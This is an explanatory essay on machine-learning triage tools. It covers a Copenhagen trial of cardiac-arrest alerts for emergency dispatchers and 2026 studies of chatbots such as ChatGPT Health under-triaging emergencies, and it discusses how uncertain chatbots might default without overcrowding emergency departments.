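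*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen that tested the effect of showing or withholding a model's alerts. The model analysed emergency calls and updated its estimate of whether the call involved a cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The final analysis covered 654 calls that the model had flagged and that a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests.

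| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Every alert in the analysis was correct, so the trial measured how much withholding correct predictions worsened results, and found little or no effect. But it can't rule out a moderate one. A rough calculation from the table gives a range from 2 points worse to 7 points better with the alert, and the team had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

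In the trial, a dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't know whether the model suspected nothing, the trial had hidden the alert, or the software had not processed the call. A quarter of all calls went unprocessed because the servers were too small. Dispatchers still recognised nine in ten of the arrests whose alerts were hidden, so most of them did not treat a missing alert as proof that the patient was well. They may also have learned from alerts on earlier calls, which would have made the trial's two groups more alike.

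Silence was probably more dangerous in the calls that the model did not flag. Across all 1,110 confirmed arrests that it processed, the model identified 85.0 per cent and dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. In the trial calls, which the model had flagged, dispatchers recognised about 92 per cent. If they had recognised the same share of every flagged arrest, those would make up about 78 per cent of all arrests (0.85 × 0.92), which matches their overall rate. They would then have recognised almost none of the arrests that the model missed. The two sets of calls are not quite the same, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the same calls were hard for both. If so, dispatchers are a weak fallback when the model misses an arrest.

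### The price of more alerts

Lowering the alert threshold makes a model stay silent less often but produces more false alarms. In Copenhagen, 82 per cent of the alerts that dispatchers could see were false. Dispatchers seem to have discounted the alerts, since 22 cardiac arrests went unrecognised even with a correct alert on the screen.

Alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alerts are false, is a plausible explanation. Blomberg and colleagues did not measure it, but they recommend fewer false alerts and more training. The alerts also came without reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had no quick way to judge whether to believe them.

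If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. This seems worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes, provided that the city has ambulances to spare.

Designers of hospital models face the same choice. In one test of 553 patients, Wu and colleagues' model missed about a third (22) of the 64 critical ones. By a rough calculation, it flagged 147 patients, 105 of them falsely. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed patients, but nurses would have to check more false alarms.

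### Chatbots with nobody behind them

A person who types symptoms into a chatbot at home may have no nurse or dispatcher to turn to. If the chatbot gives no answer, they have to rely on their own judgement, even though they asked because they doubted it.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how soon to see a clinician. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 per cent) under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

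The 51.6 per cent error rate comes from only two hard cases, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it does not apply to emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors in the 64 responses. In one response, the system identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it. The system made no such errors in 128 responses in a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

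Later tests used other chatbots and medical conditions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, *Large language models for late-life depression* covers older people with depression, and *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* covers cancer patients who phone for advice during treatment.

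| Cases | Chatbot | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack and ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% |
| Four textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0% |
| High-risk breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 22% |
| Depression in later life, all levels of urgency | ChatGPT | 10% |
| | Gemini | 16% |
| | Doubao | 22% |
| Cancer treatment, all levels of urgency | ChatGPT | 5% |
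| | OpenEvidence | 10% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because some cover only urgent cases and others cover all cases. The cancer test is the most encouraging, since no chatbot advised home care for a high-risk patient. All these tests used written cases, but real users often leave out symptoms or describe them badly.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 per cent of answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency. A confidence threshold that withheld every answer without a high rating would have removed about 73 answers but none of these errors.

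In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) set a model to give nearly the same answer each time to symptoms described in Japanese. The answers became more repeatable, but the model still under-triaged urgent symptoms. A system that abstains when its repeated answers disagree would miss such errors.

Some safeguards also fail to appear for reasons unrelated to the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested messages from a patient with suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the plain message, but in none of the 16 when the message also mentioned normal blood tests, even though the patient's risk was the same.

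### What "I cannot say" should become

In the ChatGPT Health test, the system had to choose one of four letters and could not express uncertainty or ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same emergency cases to six other models in several formats. Under-triage was 17 per cent with the original instructions, 50 per cent when the models answered patient-style messages in their own words, and 21 per cent when they answered those messages with a single letter.

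The under-triage rate for free-text answers is high partly because of how they were scored. All of the under-triaged answers recommended same-day care, but the scale has no letter for that, so the scorers counted it as care within 24 to 48 hours. Also, 60 per cent of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. The test ended after one message, so it did not measure how the models would have responded to the patient's reply.

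These conditional answers are a good model for how a chatbot should express doubt. It can ask the one question that would change its advice, rather than reply "I cannot say", and tell the person what to do if they can't answer, since some people will be too ill or frightened to reply. If a home test for ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, would settle the matter, the chatbot should ask for the result and tell anyone without a test kit to go to hospital now.

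A question only adds delay if the answer can't change the advice. The man in the asthma case had used his inhaler four times without relief, so he needed to go to the emergency department whatever he answered. Asking about his speech would probably have made the error more likely, because ChatGPT Health treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

If the chatbot advises someone to stay at home, it should also list the signs that mean they need help and say how soon to seek it, which doctors call safety-netting. In the depression test, the chatbots gave complete safety-netting advice in only 50 to 73 per cent of the cases where it applied. Between 2 and 6 per cent of the answers contained no clear triage recommendation, so people receiving them would have had neither advice nor a default to follow.

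### Sending doubtful cases to hospital

The simplest default is to send everyone the chatbot is unsure about to urgent care. With the same penalties of 50 and 1, this is right if the chance of an emergency is above about 2 per cent. But each extra visit delays other patients. If crowding raises the penalty for an unnecessary visit from 1 to 5, the break-even point rises to about 9 per cent (5 in 55).

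Crowding does real damage. Ingielewicz and colleagues link it to patients getting worse, longer stays and more deaths in hospital. A simple queue shows how quickly it builds up. Suppose a department can treat 20 patients an hour and patients arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. If treatment times also vary at random, the average wait in hours is:

λ ÷ (20 × (20 − λ))

| Arrivals per hour | Average wait | Average wait with 5% more arrivals |
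|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 16 | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 18 | 27 minutes | 52 minutes |

The extra patients add about 20 seconds to the average wait in a half-empty department, but nearly double it in one that is already 90 per cent full. Nurses still see the sickest patients first, so most of the delay falls on priorities 3 and 4, which include some unrecognised urgent cases.

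A popular chatbot could easily produce an increase of that size. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million US adults who use the tool for health advice each day. Suppose the tool's assessment is uncertain for 1 per cent of them, and it advises all of those people to go to hospital. If one in 20 of them goes who would otherwise have stayed at home, that adds 20,000 visits a day. This is a 5 per cent increase if US emergency departments see about 400,000 patients a day.

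The default should therefore depend on which options the chatbot is unsure about. If it is unsure whether a patient should stay at home or see a doctor, it can recommend an appointment without adding to the emergency queue. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases, usually to a routine appointment, and sent none to an emergency department.

If the choice is between a doctor's appointment and an emergency department, the person should go to the emergency department unless a quick check can settle the question. But when physicians considered both options acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 73 per cent of the time.
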